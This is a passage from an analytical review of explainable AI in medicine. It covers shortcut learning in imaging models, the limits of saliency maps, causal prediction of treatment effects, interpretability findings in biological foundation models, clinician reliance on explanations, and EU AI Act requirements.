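The audit also supports the warning about external validation. The models relied on how patients were positioned, and positioning differed similarly in both datasets, so this shortcut could have raised the external scores too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This estimate is less certain because part of their argument is that networks can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, which does not prove that the COVID-19 models used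 sex to make predictions.

They also conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their work makes a good case for auditors using explanations, because auditors can follow up a suspicious map with an experiment. But these auditors already had strong reasons to suspect shortcuts, because they knew how the training data was put together.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

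In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a shortcut they don't already suspect. They planted shortcuts in the training data so that they knew what each faulty model relied on. In one dataset of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images changed its answer to the category paired with that shortcut more than 85% of the time.

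Four saliency methods marked the tag when a faulty model analysed a tagged image. The average similarity between their maps and an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps for a sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A reviewer could therefore reject a good model for a fault it did not have. None of the methods reliably detected a blurred background, which is much harder to see than a tag.

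A reviewer who does not know about a shortcut may also look only at images without it, so the explanations have no tag to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often do contain information about a model's reliance on a shortcut, but in forms that people tend not to notice. Software that compares explanations might therefore detect some shortcuts that a person would miss.

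Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The model identified dog breeds, so the experiment provides little evidence about clinicians' medical knowledge. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

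| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people more cautious about the faulty model, but no group clearly rejected it. When people were warned, only the group that saw named concepts clearly rejected it. The concept-based method measures how much a model relies on a concept the user specifies, such as a tag, so it can test for a shortcut only if someone has already thought of it.

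Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* notes that audits using explanations have repeatedly found hidden faults in accurate models, although these successes do not show how many faults the audits missed. *RoentMod* (2025) points out that experts have to look through large sets of saliency maps to find a shortcut, and proposes using artificially edited X-rays instead. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) stresses that some shortcuts are invisible to people. A radiologist could therefore look straight at the highlighted area and see nothing wrong. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps where in an image a model finds its shortcuts, but still starts from patient characteristics the auditor already knows about.

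### How much testing medical AI has had

Premise 6 is little help to hospitals if they cannot find good tests of the products they want to buy. In 2025, Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined the public summaries of 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by August 2024. According to the summaries, 505 devices (56%) had clinical performance studies and 218 (24%) had none. Only 41 of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and only 12 were randomized. Manufacturers may have run other trials that do not appear in the summaries, but a hospital relying on the summaries would find randomized evidence for little more than 1% of the devices.

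In 2025, Noa Antonissen and colleagues found peer-reviewed studies for 66% of 173 radiology AI products on sale in Europe, up from 36% in a similar survey in 2020. Many of these studies measured accuracy rather than the effect on patients.

In 2023, Hatherley and colleagues still noted a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI improved patients' health. In early 2026, the Swedish MASAI trial published its final results on AI in breast cancer screening. It had randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), and radiologists had far fewer images to read. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because the trial tested the scores and the marks together, it cannot show whether the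 marks made any difference.

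## Where biological mechanisms decide: the case for interpretability

In the MASAI trial, radiologists did not need to know what had produced the AI's risk scores, because any high score meant that two of them read the mammogram instead of one. Other decisions, such as the choice between two cancer drugs that act on different tumours, depend on the biology.

For decisions like these, defenders of interpretability say that testing cannot replace understanding. Their argument combines three claims:

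1. Choosing a treatment requires an intervention effect, which a risk prediction does not supply.
2. A test covers only patients like those who took part. Doctors who know the mechanism can also judge what is likely to happen to others.
3. In research, the explanation is itself the product. A company cannot design a drug against a risk score, because it needs to know which protein to target.

### Why a patient at higher risk may gain less

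Suppose a drug prevents strokes caused by blood clots from the heart, and an accurate model estimates the stroke risk of two patients who do not take it. The first patient's risk is 40%, mostly because of narrowed neck arteries, which the drug barely affects. The second patient's risk is 15%, mostly because of an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
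| Risk of stroke without the drug | 40% | 15% |
| Risk of stroke with the drug | 38% | 9% |
| Gain from the drug | 2 points | 6 points |
| Added risk of serious bleeding | 3 points | 3 points |

If a serious bleed is as bad as a stroke, the drug does the first patient slightly more harm than good but clearly benefits the second. A doctor who prescribed it to everyone with a risk above 20% would treat only the first.

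A SHAP chart might help a little here. If it ranked the narrowed arteries highest for the first patient, a doctor who knew how the drug worked could guess that the drug would do little. But the chart would not estimate the drug's benefit, and the arteries might rank high only because they correlate with something else. Most of the useful information would come from the doctor's knowledge of the drug.

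A patient's benefit equals their risk multiplied by the fraction of it the drug removes. The drug removes 5% of the first patient's risk and 40% of the second's. If it removed 20% of everyone's risk, the first patient would benefit by 8 points and the second by 3, and ranking patients by risk would also rank them by benefit. Doctors make roughly this assumption when they prescribe statins by predicted risk, because trials have found fairly similar relative reductions across risk levels. An ordinary prediction model combined with a trial result can therefore be enough to guide treatment. This approach fails when the relative effect varies a lot between patients, as it can when they have the same disease for different biological reasons.

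Psychiatrists have argued over how serious this limitation is. Krishnadas and colleagues concluded that a non-causal prediction model "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call this overstated, because such models aim to estimate a patient's risk, not to show what an intervention would do. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review, suggests using risk estimates to plan monitoring and care, but warns that a high risk does not establish that a particular therapy will help.

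### Prediction under intervention

Researchers can also build models that estimate the benefit directly. In prediction under intervention, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes it, a model estimates what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment strategy. Comparing two strategies gives the intervention effect for patients with characteristics $x$:

$$\text{effect}(x)=P(Y^{1}=1\mid X=x)-P(Y^{0}=1\mid X=x)$$

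Here $Y^{1}$ is 1 if the patient would have a stroke with the drug, and $Y^{0}$ is 1 if the patient would have one without it. For the second patient, the effect is 9% − 15%, or −6 points. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person, so the model has to infer one of them from other patients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) lists three assumptions that make this possible:

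- **Consistency:** the treatment in the records is the same as the one the doctor is considering.
- **No interference:** one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Vaccines break this assumption, because they also protect people who did not receive them.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** among patients with the same recorded characteristics, it is as if chance had decided who was treated.

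The data also have to include similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment. Otherwise the model has to extrapolate one of the two outcomes.

The assumption about confounding is often the hardest to defend. In the hypothetical records below, doctors gave a drug mostly to patients with severe disease.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 6 of 100 died (6%) | 40 of 400 died (10%) |
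| Severe disease | 128 of 400 died (32%) | 40 of 100 died (40%) |
| All patients | 134 of 500 died (26.8%) | 80 of 500 died (16%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death in both groups, but treated patients die more often overall because they were sicker to begin with. This is called confounding by indication. G-computation, a standard remedy, predicts every patient's outcome with and without the drug. It predicts 190 deaths if all 1,000 patients take the drug and 250 if none do, an average reduction of 6 percentage points. If the records do not include severity, the same method estimates that the drug raises the risk by 10.8 points, and the error cannot be detected from those records.

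Randomization avoids this problem, so developers usually prefer trial data for models of individual benefit, as *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* notes. But most trials are only large enough to measure an average effect. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug works better in one half of the patients than in the other. Each half gives an estimate with twice the variance of the overall one, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many patients.

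Some developers take a treatment's effect from trials and build it into a prediction model as a fixed number. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tested this on the records of 4 million people in the UK and found that, for blood pressure treatment, the risk estimates became inconsistent over repeated visits. This can happen because the drug has already lowered the patient's blood pressure by the second visit, so subtracting the drug's full effect from the new estimate counts the same benefit twice. The researchers removed the inconsistency, without losing discrimination, by modelling how the treatment works through blood pressure, which required them to assume that they knew the causal structure.

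These models are also harder to check than ordinary ones. The developers of a decision tool for advanced lung cancer acknowledge in *Protocol for the development and validation of a risk score* that the usual measures of accuracy are not valid for such predictions, and they plan to use adapted versions. Researchers with trial data can at least check predictions for groups of patients. If a model predicts a gain of 6 percentage points for 1,000 trial participants, the event rate should be about 6 percentage points lower among treated participants than among the rest.

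None of this requires an interpretable model. A causal forest averages many decision trees to estimate how a treatment's effect varies, and can be as hard to follow as any other black box. Carriero and colleagues warn that an explanation of its output would not be causal in every respect. It might show that the drug works better in patients with grey hair, when the real reason is that older patients more often have the kind of clot it prevents.

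The claim about treatment decisions is therefore correct, but it supports causal study design more than explainable AI. Critics of explanations also accept the claim because it follows from their first premise.

### Patients unlike those in the trial

Trials exclude many patients whom doctors still have to treat, and knowing a biological mechanism can help. Lithium's effect on mood remains poorly understood, but doctors know that the drug leaves the body almost entirely through the kidneys. They can therefore predict that it will build up in a patient with failing kidneys, even if no trial included such a patient. A doctor can make a useful judgment about one part of how a drug works without understanding the rest.

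Doctors can also use mechanisms to identify patients whom a drug will not help. Cetuximab, a drug for bowel cancer, blocks a receptor that signals tumour cells to grow. The protein KRAS passes the signal on, and some mutations leave KRAS permanently switched on. Blocking the receptor should achieve little in tumours with these mutations. In 2008 Christos Karapetis and colleagues tested this using tumour samples from a randomized trial. Patients without a KRAS mutation lived for a median of 9.5 months with cetuximab and 4.8 months without it. Patients with a mutation lived for about four and a half months with or without the drug. An average over all the patients would have hidden this difference, which researchers knew to look for because they understood the mechanism.

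To apply knowledge of biological mechanisms to an AI prediction, a doctor has to know something about what the model uses. Suppose a model estimates kidney disease from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A patient who has lost a lot of muscle produces less creatinine, so the reading can look normal even though the kidneys are failing. If the model is a short formula, the doctor can see how heavily it depends on creatinine and recognise that it probably underestimates this patient's kidney disease. The doctor can then check with cystatin C, a blood marker that depends much less on muscle.

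A faithful SHAP chart could prompt the same check, but an unfaithful one could hide the model's dependence on creatinine and leave the doctor confident in a bad estimate. An interpretable model is safer here because the doctor sees the actual formula. The model does not need to be causal, because the doctor knows how muscle affects creatinine.

Often the biological mechanism is unknown. Blackman and Veerapen cite estimates that as many as two in three patients never get a biological explanation for one or more of their symptoms. Neither the doctor's judgment nor the model's output can be guided by a known mechanism for those symptoms.

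### When reasoning from mechanism misled doctors

Critics of explainability reply that relying on mechanisms has also led to serious mistakes in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen quote two of the critics' examples, and the trials in those cases show how large the mistakes were.

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in patients whose extra beats the drugs were known to suppress. In results published in 1991, 8.3% of the patients who took encainide or flecainide had died (63 of 755), more than double the 3.5% of those who took a placebo (26 of 743).

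For much of the 20th century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. They believed the cancer spread outwards from the tumour, so removing more tissue would prevent it from returning. In the 1970s, Bernard Fisher and colleagues randomly assigned 1,665 women to radical mastectomy or less extensive treatments. After 25 years, they found no significant difference in survival.

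Both theories were plausible, and the first was partly right. A mechanism can be real while other effects of the treatment outweigh it, and a doctor who knows only about the mechanism will not anticipate the others. Judgments about unusual patients carry the same danger, because there is little evidence to correct a mistaken theory.

The lack of a known mechanism can also mislead. In the 18th century, Percivall Pott noticed that chimney sweeps had an unusual amount of cancer, though nothing known in biology at the time supported a link. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill used this example in 1965 to argue that researchers should welcome a biologically plausible cause but not insist on one.

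According to Mattioli and Pelillo, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that a causal claim needs evidence of both a mechanism and a statistical dependence. Requiring evidence of a mechanism seems too strict for prescribing, because a large randomized trial can show that a treatment works even when nobody knows how. The requirement for statistical evidence is much easier to accept, because a mechanism that nobody has tested against patients' outcomes is weak grounds for treatment, whether it came from a doctor or an AI model.

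### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In research, a wrong hypothesis usually wastes an experiment instead of harming a patient. Babic and colleagues criticize post hoc explanation but exempt researchers who test their hypotheses. Several research teams have recently examined the inner workings of biological models to look for hypotheses to test.

One project began with Pleiades, a model developed by the company Prima Mente and trained on human DNA and its methylation, the small chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the interpretability company investigated what the model was using:

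1. The researchers trained small programs to read biological properties from Pleiades' internal representation of each fragment. These recovered methylation and fragment length accurately, but did less well on where in the genome a fragment came from.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to detect Alzheimer's, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
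3. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 possible inputs. They then selected inputs repeatedly on resampled versions of the data from 81 people and kept the 11 that were chosen at least 90% of the time.
4. They built a logistic regression from those 11 inputs and tested it on 25 people from another group.

Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, and the researchers had expected methylation to be the dominant signal. They therefore built similar models from the better-known signals for comparison.

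| Inputs | AUROC in the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The researchers' final fragment-length model did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which is some evidence that the signal is not common to all degenerative brain diseases. But 25 people is a very small sample, and the interval for fragment length runs from barely better than chance to almost perfect. It also overlaps widely with the intervals for the other signals.

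Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected instead of the disease. For example, white blood cells that burst while a sample waits to be processed release longer DNA. If staff handled patients' samples differently from the other samples, fragment length could predict the diagnosis even if it had nothing to do with the brain. The test on a second group makes it less likely that the result was a chance finding in the first, but it would not reveal a problem that both groups shared.

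This result is better described as a promising lead, although the company's *Life Sciences* page calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). The explanation was useful because it drew attention to a signal that researchers had not considered for this disease, and the test then gave that signal some independent support. The result in the 25 people would hold even if the sparse autoencoder had described Pleiades inaccurately.

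To be useful for diagnosis, a biomarker only needs a stable association with the disease, so fragment length could help diagnose Alzheimer's without playing any part in causing it. A drug target has to affect the disease, and showing that it does takes a different kind of experiment.

### From an explanation to a drug target

ProteinTalks is a model of how proteins in a cell change after a disturbance such as a drug. *A perturbation proteomics-based foundation model for virtual cell construction* reports that its developers built it on more than 38 million protein measurements from disturbed breast cancer cells. They used SHAP to look for proteins associated with resistance, and it pointed to AKR1C3. They then tested this protein's proposed role with small interfering RNA, which makes a cell produce less of a chosen protein. The review *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* says the experiment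 supported that role.

The experiment provided causal evidence that SHAP could not. A protein can rank highly in SHAP just because its level rises and falls with the real cause of resistance. If so, reducing the protein itself should not affect resistance. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* therefore treats SHAP here as a source of hypotheses, not as evidence of a mechanism. It also describes the case as an exception, made possible by unusually rich data. Because the experiment used laboratory cells, it does not show that a drug against AKR1C3 would help patients.

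Laboratory work can test a model's predictions without testing the explanation for them. *A novel explainable AI for revealing determinants of cancer drug response* describes a model that predicts whether a drug will work on cancer cells. The researchers tested it with pictilisib, a drug that blocks a growth pathway called PI3K, and the model was right for five of six cell lines. SHAP had highlighted genes in that pathway, and the paper presents the experiment as support for this interpretation as well. But the experiment checked only the predictions. Nobody altered the highlighted genes to see whether the response changed, so the main evidence for the explanation is that it agrees with known biology, which makes it plausible.

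### Explanations that found biology but not causes

Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells, provides a clear example of an extracted explanation that failed. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) broke the model's internal activity into 82,525 features. About 52% of them matched entries in databases of known biology, such as cell division or DNA repair.

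The features also seemed faithful to the model. When Kendiukhov switched off one of 50 selected features, the model's output typically changed more than twice as much for the genes associated with that feature as for other genes. An explanation built from these features would therefore have looked right to a biologist and described the model reasonably well.

Kendiukhov then tested whether the features captured how genes control each other, using data from experiments in which researchers had suppressed individual genes. These included the genes for 48 transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. If Geneformer had learned these relationships, suppressing a transcription factor should have changed the features linked to the genes it is known to control. This happened for only 3 of the 48 (6.2%), far below the 30% goal Kendiukhov had set.

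Analysing cells from more tissues raised the number to 5, but none of the original 3 was among them, which suggests that some or all of the successes were due to chance. The database of known targets is incomplete, so the test may also have missed some real successes. At least one of the model's features changed in 92 of 100 cases when a gene was suppressed, but the changes mostly did not correspond to the genes that the suppression should affect.

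Reading attention scores, a related method, had a similar problem. Many biological models contain these scores, which show how strongly the model connects one gene with another, but not necessarily which genes control which. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the scores predicted the effects of suppressing genes with an AUROC of 0.70, while simple measures of individual genes reached 0.81 to 0.88.

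In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue that interpretability research interprets "the model, not the world". They acknowledge successes, such as features in protein models that correspond to known binding sites. But they cite a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets without having learned Newton's laws, so interpreting it could not reveal the law of gravity. They suggest building models around reusable mechanisms from the start, though this remains mainly a proposal.

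Training on interventions may help. Ota (2026), in *Central Dogma Transformer II*, trained a model on experiments that suppressed individual genes and tested it on five genes it had not seen. Its predictions correlated well with the experimental results (0.84 on average). Its internal connections also recovered members of a known gene network 6.6 times as often as expected by chance. Because the network was already known, this result shows that the method can find real biology, but not yet that it can find anything new.

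A feature that is accurate in some genomes may not work in others. Researchers had found a feature in Evo 2, a model of DNA, that responds to viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting such DNA, tested the feature on other genomes. The feature marked the viral regions cleanly in some, but in others it responded to the wrong regions or gave a noisy signal. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a classifier built on the same model scored 0.680.

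### Finding causes without opening the model

Interpretability seems to be most needed in the search for disease-causing gene variants. Studies that compare the DNA of people with and without a disease usually identify a stretch of the genome, not the responsible variant, because people inherit neighbouring variants together. *From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms*, a review of the problem, argues that even a ranked list of genes is not enough, because researchers need to know which variant affects which gene, and in which kind of cell, before they can design an experiment.

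But a black box can supply much of this. AlphaGenome 2, a Google DeepMind model, takes a DNA sequence a million letters long and predicts gene activity in a chosen type of cell. A researcher can change one letter of the sequence and compare the two predictions. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that the model doubled the share of known causal variants it could find while keeping 90% of its selections correct. They also used it to score 7 million common variants.

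This result depends on what the model predicts and doesn't require anyone to understand its internal calculations. Blackman and Veerapen likewise note that researchers can study how a black box's outputs change with its inputs. So in discovery the goal is to explain the disease, and explaining the model is only one way to do that. Explaining the model is most useful when researchers do not know which inputs to vary, as with the DNA fragments in the Alzheimer's project.

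### Matching the kind of interpretability to the decision

The word "interpretability" covers several things that meet different needs.

| Decision | What it requires | Use of a post hoc explanation | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely to monitor a patient under current care | An accurate, well-calibrated risk estimate | Not essential | External validation |
| Which treatment to give | A causal model, readable or not | Cannot supply the effect | Randomized trial |
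| Whether a prediction applies to an unusual patient | Knowledge of what the model uses, ideally from an interpretable formula, plus medical knowledge | Can prompt a check if it is faithful | Another measurement in that patient |
| Which biomarker to investigate | A candidate signal | A source of hypotheses | New patients, preferably from elsewhere |
| Which protein or gene to target | A candidate cause | A source of hypotheses | An experiment that changes the candidate |

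The critics' argument applies fully to treatment decisions, where a doctor who mistakes an association for a causal effect may harm a patient. It applies partly to unusual patients, because an interpretable formula removes the doubt about whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but the doctor can still reason from a false theory. In scientific discovery, the objections about causes and faithfulness are much weaker once someone runs the right experiment. Blackman and Veerapen add that the main purpose of clinical AI is to support care, so its value for science does not settle whether clinicians need explanations.

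Plausibility can still mislead researchers in the laboratory. Nobody can test 82,525 features, so researchers have to choose, and the obvious candidates are those that match known biology. Nearly half of Geneformer's features matched nothing in the databases. Most of these may be useless, but a new mechanism would probably be among them. Fragment length also seemed an unlikely signal for Alzheimer's, and researchers who trusted only plausible explanations would have kept studying methylation.

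## When explanations should be shown or required

How easily an explanation misleads people depends on who reads it and what they can check. The Alzheimer's researchers could test fragment length on new patients before anyone relied on it, but a doctor who reads a SHAP chart between two appointments cannot test what it shows, and neither can the patient.

### Developers and auditors

Developers and auditors look for faults across thousands of cases and can follow up anything suspicious with an experiment. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends that, before any clinical evaluation, developers list the features that matter most to the model across the whole population. The list should show whether a sepsis model gives great weight to features unrelated to the known biology of sepsis. Developers should also test the explanations for faithfulness and check that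 nearly identical patients get similar ones.

The critics' argument is weakest for auditors, because they can test the model directly. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on X-ray markers can swap the markers between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and see whether the predictions change. But an odd feature in an explanation is only a reason to investigate, and finding none doesn't show that the model is sound.

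### Clinicians with one patient

The argument is much stronger for a clinician deciding about one patient. The clinician has little time, cannot experiment on the model, and has usually seen too few of its errors to know whether convincing explanations tend to accompany correct answers. The main exceptions are explanations the clinician can check against the patient, such as a bleed marked on a scan, and readable formulas that show when a model does not suit an unusual patient.

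Many clinicians still want explanations. Bakumenko and colleagues cite interviews by Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues, in which an intensive-care clinician said they "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". Clinicians in those interviews also saw a certainty score as a sort of explanation. A hospital can check such a score directly by testing its calibration.

Clinicians lack some kinds of support that a better heat map would not provide. In the Dutch interviews, Mingels and Penders found that clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with the AI's errors.

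### Patients

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions that a patient might reasonably ask after a doctor has used AI. The table pairs some of these questions with information that would answer them.

| Patient's question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Why do you think I have this disease? | The doctor's account of the findings and the alternatives |
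| Why did you follow the AI's advice? | The doctor's own reasons |
| How good is the AI? | External validation, preferably on similar patients |
| Is it racially biased? | Test results for each group |
| What information does it use about me? | A list of the inputs and the patient's recorded values |

A feature attribution answers none of these questions well. Ploug and Holm add that patients usually get an account that has been simplified twice, because the explanation method simplifies the model and the doctor then simplifies the explanation. They go too far in claiming that current methods do not explain individual results, since LIME and SHAP are designed to do so. But they are right that a list of influential inputs does not tell a patient why the doctor chose one diagnosis over another.

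Patients are also the readers least able to correct a causal misreading, such as the idea that stopping insulin would protect their kidneys. But a patient may be the only person who notices that the record is wrong. A patient wrongly listed as a smoker could spot the error and challenge the prediction. A list of the recorded values would be enough for this, without any account of how the model weighted them.

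### Committing to a diagnosis first

One proposed safeguard is for clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, this made no significant difference to final accuracy. The drug-choice experiment by Khanna and colleagues also suggests that this safeguard is not enough. Every student answered before seeing the advice, yet explanations of wrong advice still made those who had started with the right answer less accurate. Answering first may have reduced the harm, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

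Evidence from outside medicine is more favourable. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before relying on the AI, including one that asked them for an initial decision. These designs reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A hospital that chose a design by its clinicians' preferences could therefore easily pick a less effective one.

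Committing to an answer first might also make clinicians less willing to change it. That would do more harm than good in tasks like the one in the brain haemorrhage trial, where ignoring good advice did more damage than following bad advice.

### Reporting results on similar patients

Another option is to tell clinicians how often the AI was right about similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of describing an AI's performance to 272 participants. Reporting its performance on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, whereas stating its overall accuracy did not improve them. Participants did not report understanding the system any better.

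A hypothetical X-ray model shows why the overall figure can be a poor guide.

| Past cases | AI right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard X-rays | 760 of 800 | 95% |
| Portable X-rays taken at the bedside | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| All | 880 of 1,000 | 88% |

A doctor looking at a portable X-ray would trust the model far too much if told only that it is 88% accurate overall. Reporting that it is 60% accurate on portable X-rays corrects this without explaining how the model works. The 60% figure is a test result, so critics of explanations can support reporting it.

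The method needs past cases with known outcomes, and there will often be few of them. If the AI was right in 12 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Someone also has to decide which cases count as similar. Matching patients by age and symptoms would not help if the model's errors depend on the scanner.

Gurney and colleagues compared ways of reporting performance, so their experiment does not show that a record of similar cases works better than an explanation. It also does not show how a hospital's clinicians would use such a record with real patients.

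### Showing explanations selectively

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident or the user is less competent. They simulated both policies using the results of their experiment, rather than testing them, and concluded that selective explanation could create up to 43% more value than explaining everything.

Their calculation leaves out how many decisions each policy covers. The third column below shows the gains they compared, and the last column multiplies each gain by the share of decisions that would come with an explanation.

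| Policy | Decisions with an explanation | Gain in accuracy per explained decision | Gain averaged over all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explain | 100% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Explain only when the AI's confidence is above 85% | 52% | 4.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Explain only to less competent students | 50% | 4.7 points | 2.4 points |

Both selective policies therefore do worse than always explaining. They would do better only if explanations did net harm in the cases they leave out. In this experiment, explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right ($g$) and cost 4.9 points when it was wrong ($h$). If those effects stay the same, explanations help on average when the AI's chance of being right, $p$, satisfies

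$$p>\frac{h}{g+h}=\frac{4.9}{6.3+4.9}\approx 0.44$$

A confidence rule would have to identify cases in which the AI is right less than 44% of the time. The rule in the simulation did not identify such cases. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases above the threshold and 73.4% of all cases, which implies that it was right in about 72% of those below it.

The rule for less competent students has a similar problem, because explanations also helped most of the more competent ones. Only those who were unsure of their answers did worse, by an average of 0.7 points, which is well within the margin of error.

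The simulation's results also depend on the assumptions that doctors would respond as the students did and would not learn to treat a missing explanation as a sign that the AI is unsure. It also values every diagnostic error at $11,000. Khanna and colleagues put the annual value of always explaining at $1.82 billion, but their formula gives about $182 billion.

Showing explanations selectively could still make sense with other figures. If losing a point of accuracy to wrong advice mattered three times as much as gaining one from right advice, the threshold would rise from 44% to 70%. An AI with well-calibrated confidence could then identify many cases where an explanation would do more harm than good. But in those cases, a hospital should also ask whether to show the advice at all.

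### Training clinicians to read explanations

There is little evidence that training would solve the problem. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Physicians who saw some wrong advice from a language model scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those who saw only correct advice. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped, but it did not fully protect the physicians from the model's errors.

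More specific training might work better. The two physicians who looked for faults in GPT-4's rationales found them far more often when the diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians could practise looking for such faults in cases with known answers, including convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses, and learn after each case whether they had been right to trust the AI. Researchers would need to test whether clinicians still check for faults when they are on a busy ward.

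The law does not guarantee such training. The EU's AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires them only to take measures to support it. The lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would especially burden smaller ones.

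### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and two annexes largely determine which medical systems are high-risk. Annex I lists product laws, including those for medical devices, and generally covers AI devices that need an outside assessment before sale, so most diagnostic software comes under it. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting emergency calls, triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and pricing health insurance.

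Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, developers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, any known circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of patients. Developers have to describe a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable".

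This wording does not clearly require an explanation of each prediction. A developer could reasonably argue that a calibrated risk estimate with good instructions is enough. A stricter reading is possible, because the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 72* page shows that lawmakers wanted deployers to understand how a system works. But a recital only guides interpretation and does not create a separate duty. The technical standards meant to make the requirements more concrete are also late, which is one reason lawmakers gave for amending the Act.

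Article 14 covers human oversight. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an AI's output automatically or too much. Explanation tools may help people interpret the output, but Article 14 does not require them. If a written rationale made clinicians follow wrong advice more often, showing it could work against the article's purpose.

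The European Commission's *Article 86* text comes closest to a right to an explanation. It applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person considers the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a hospital might tell a patient that an AI score had suggested low priority and that a nurse had confirmed this after checking the patient's oxygen level. This would explain the decision about that patient, but not how the model calculated the score.

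The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it will not help most patients whose doctor used a diagnostic device. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For both reasons, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect.

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data. That is closer to requiring a faithful explanation, but the right generally does not apply when a doctor considers the AI's advice and then makes their own decision.

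### When the EU rules apply

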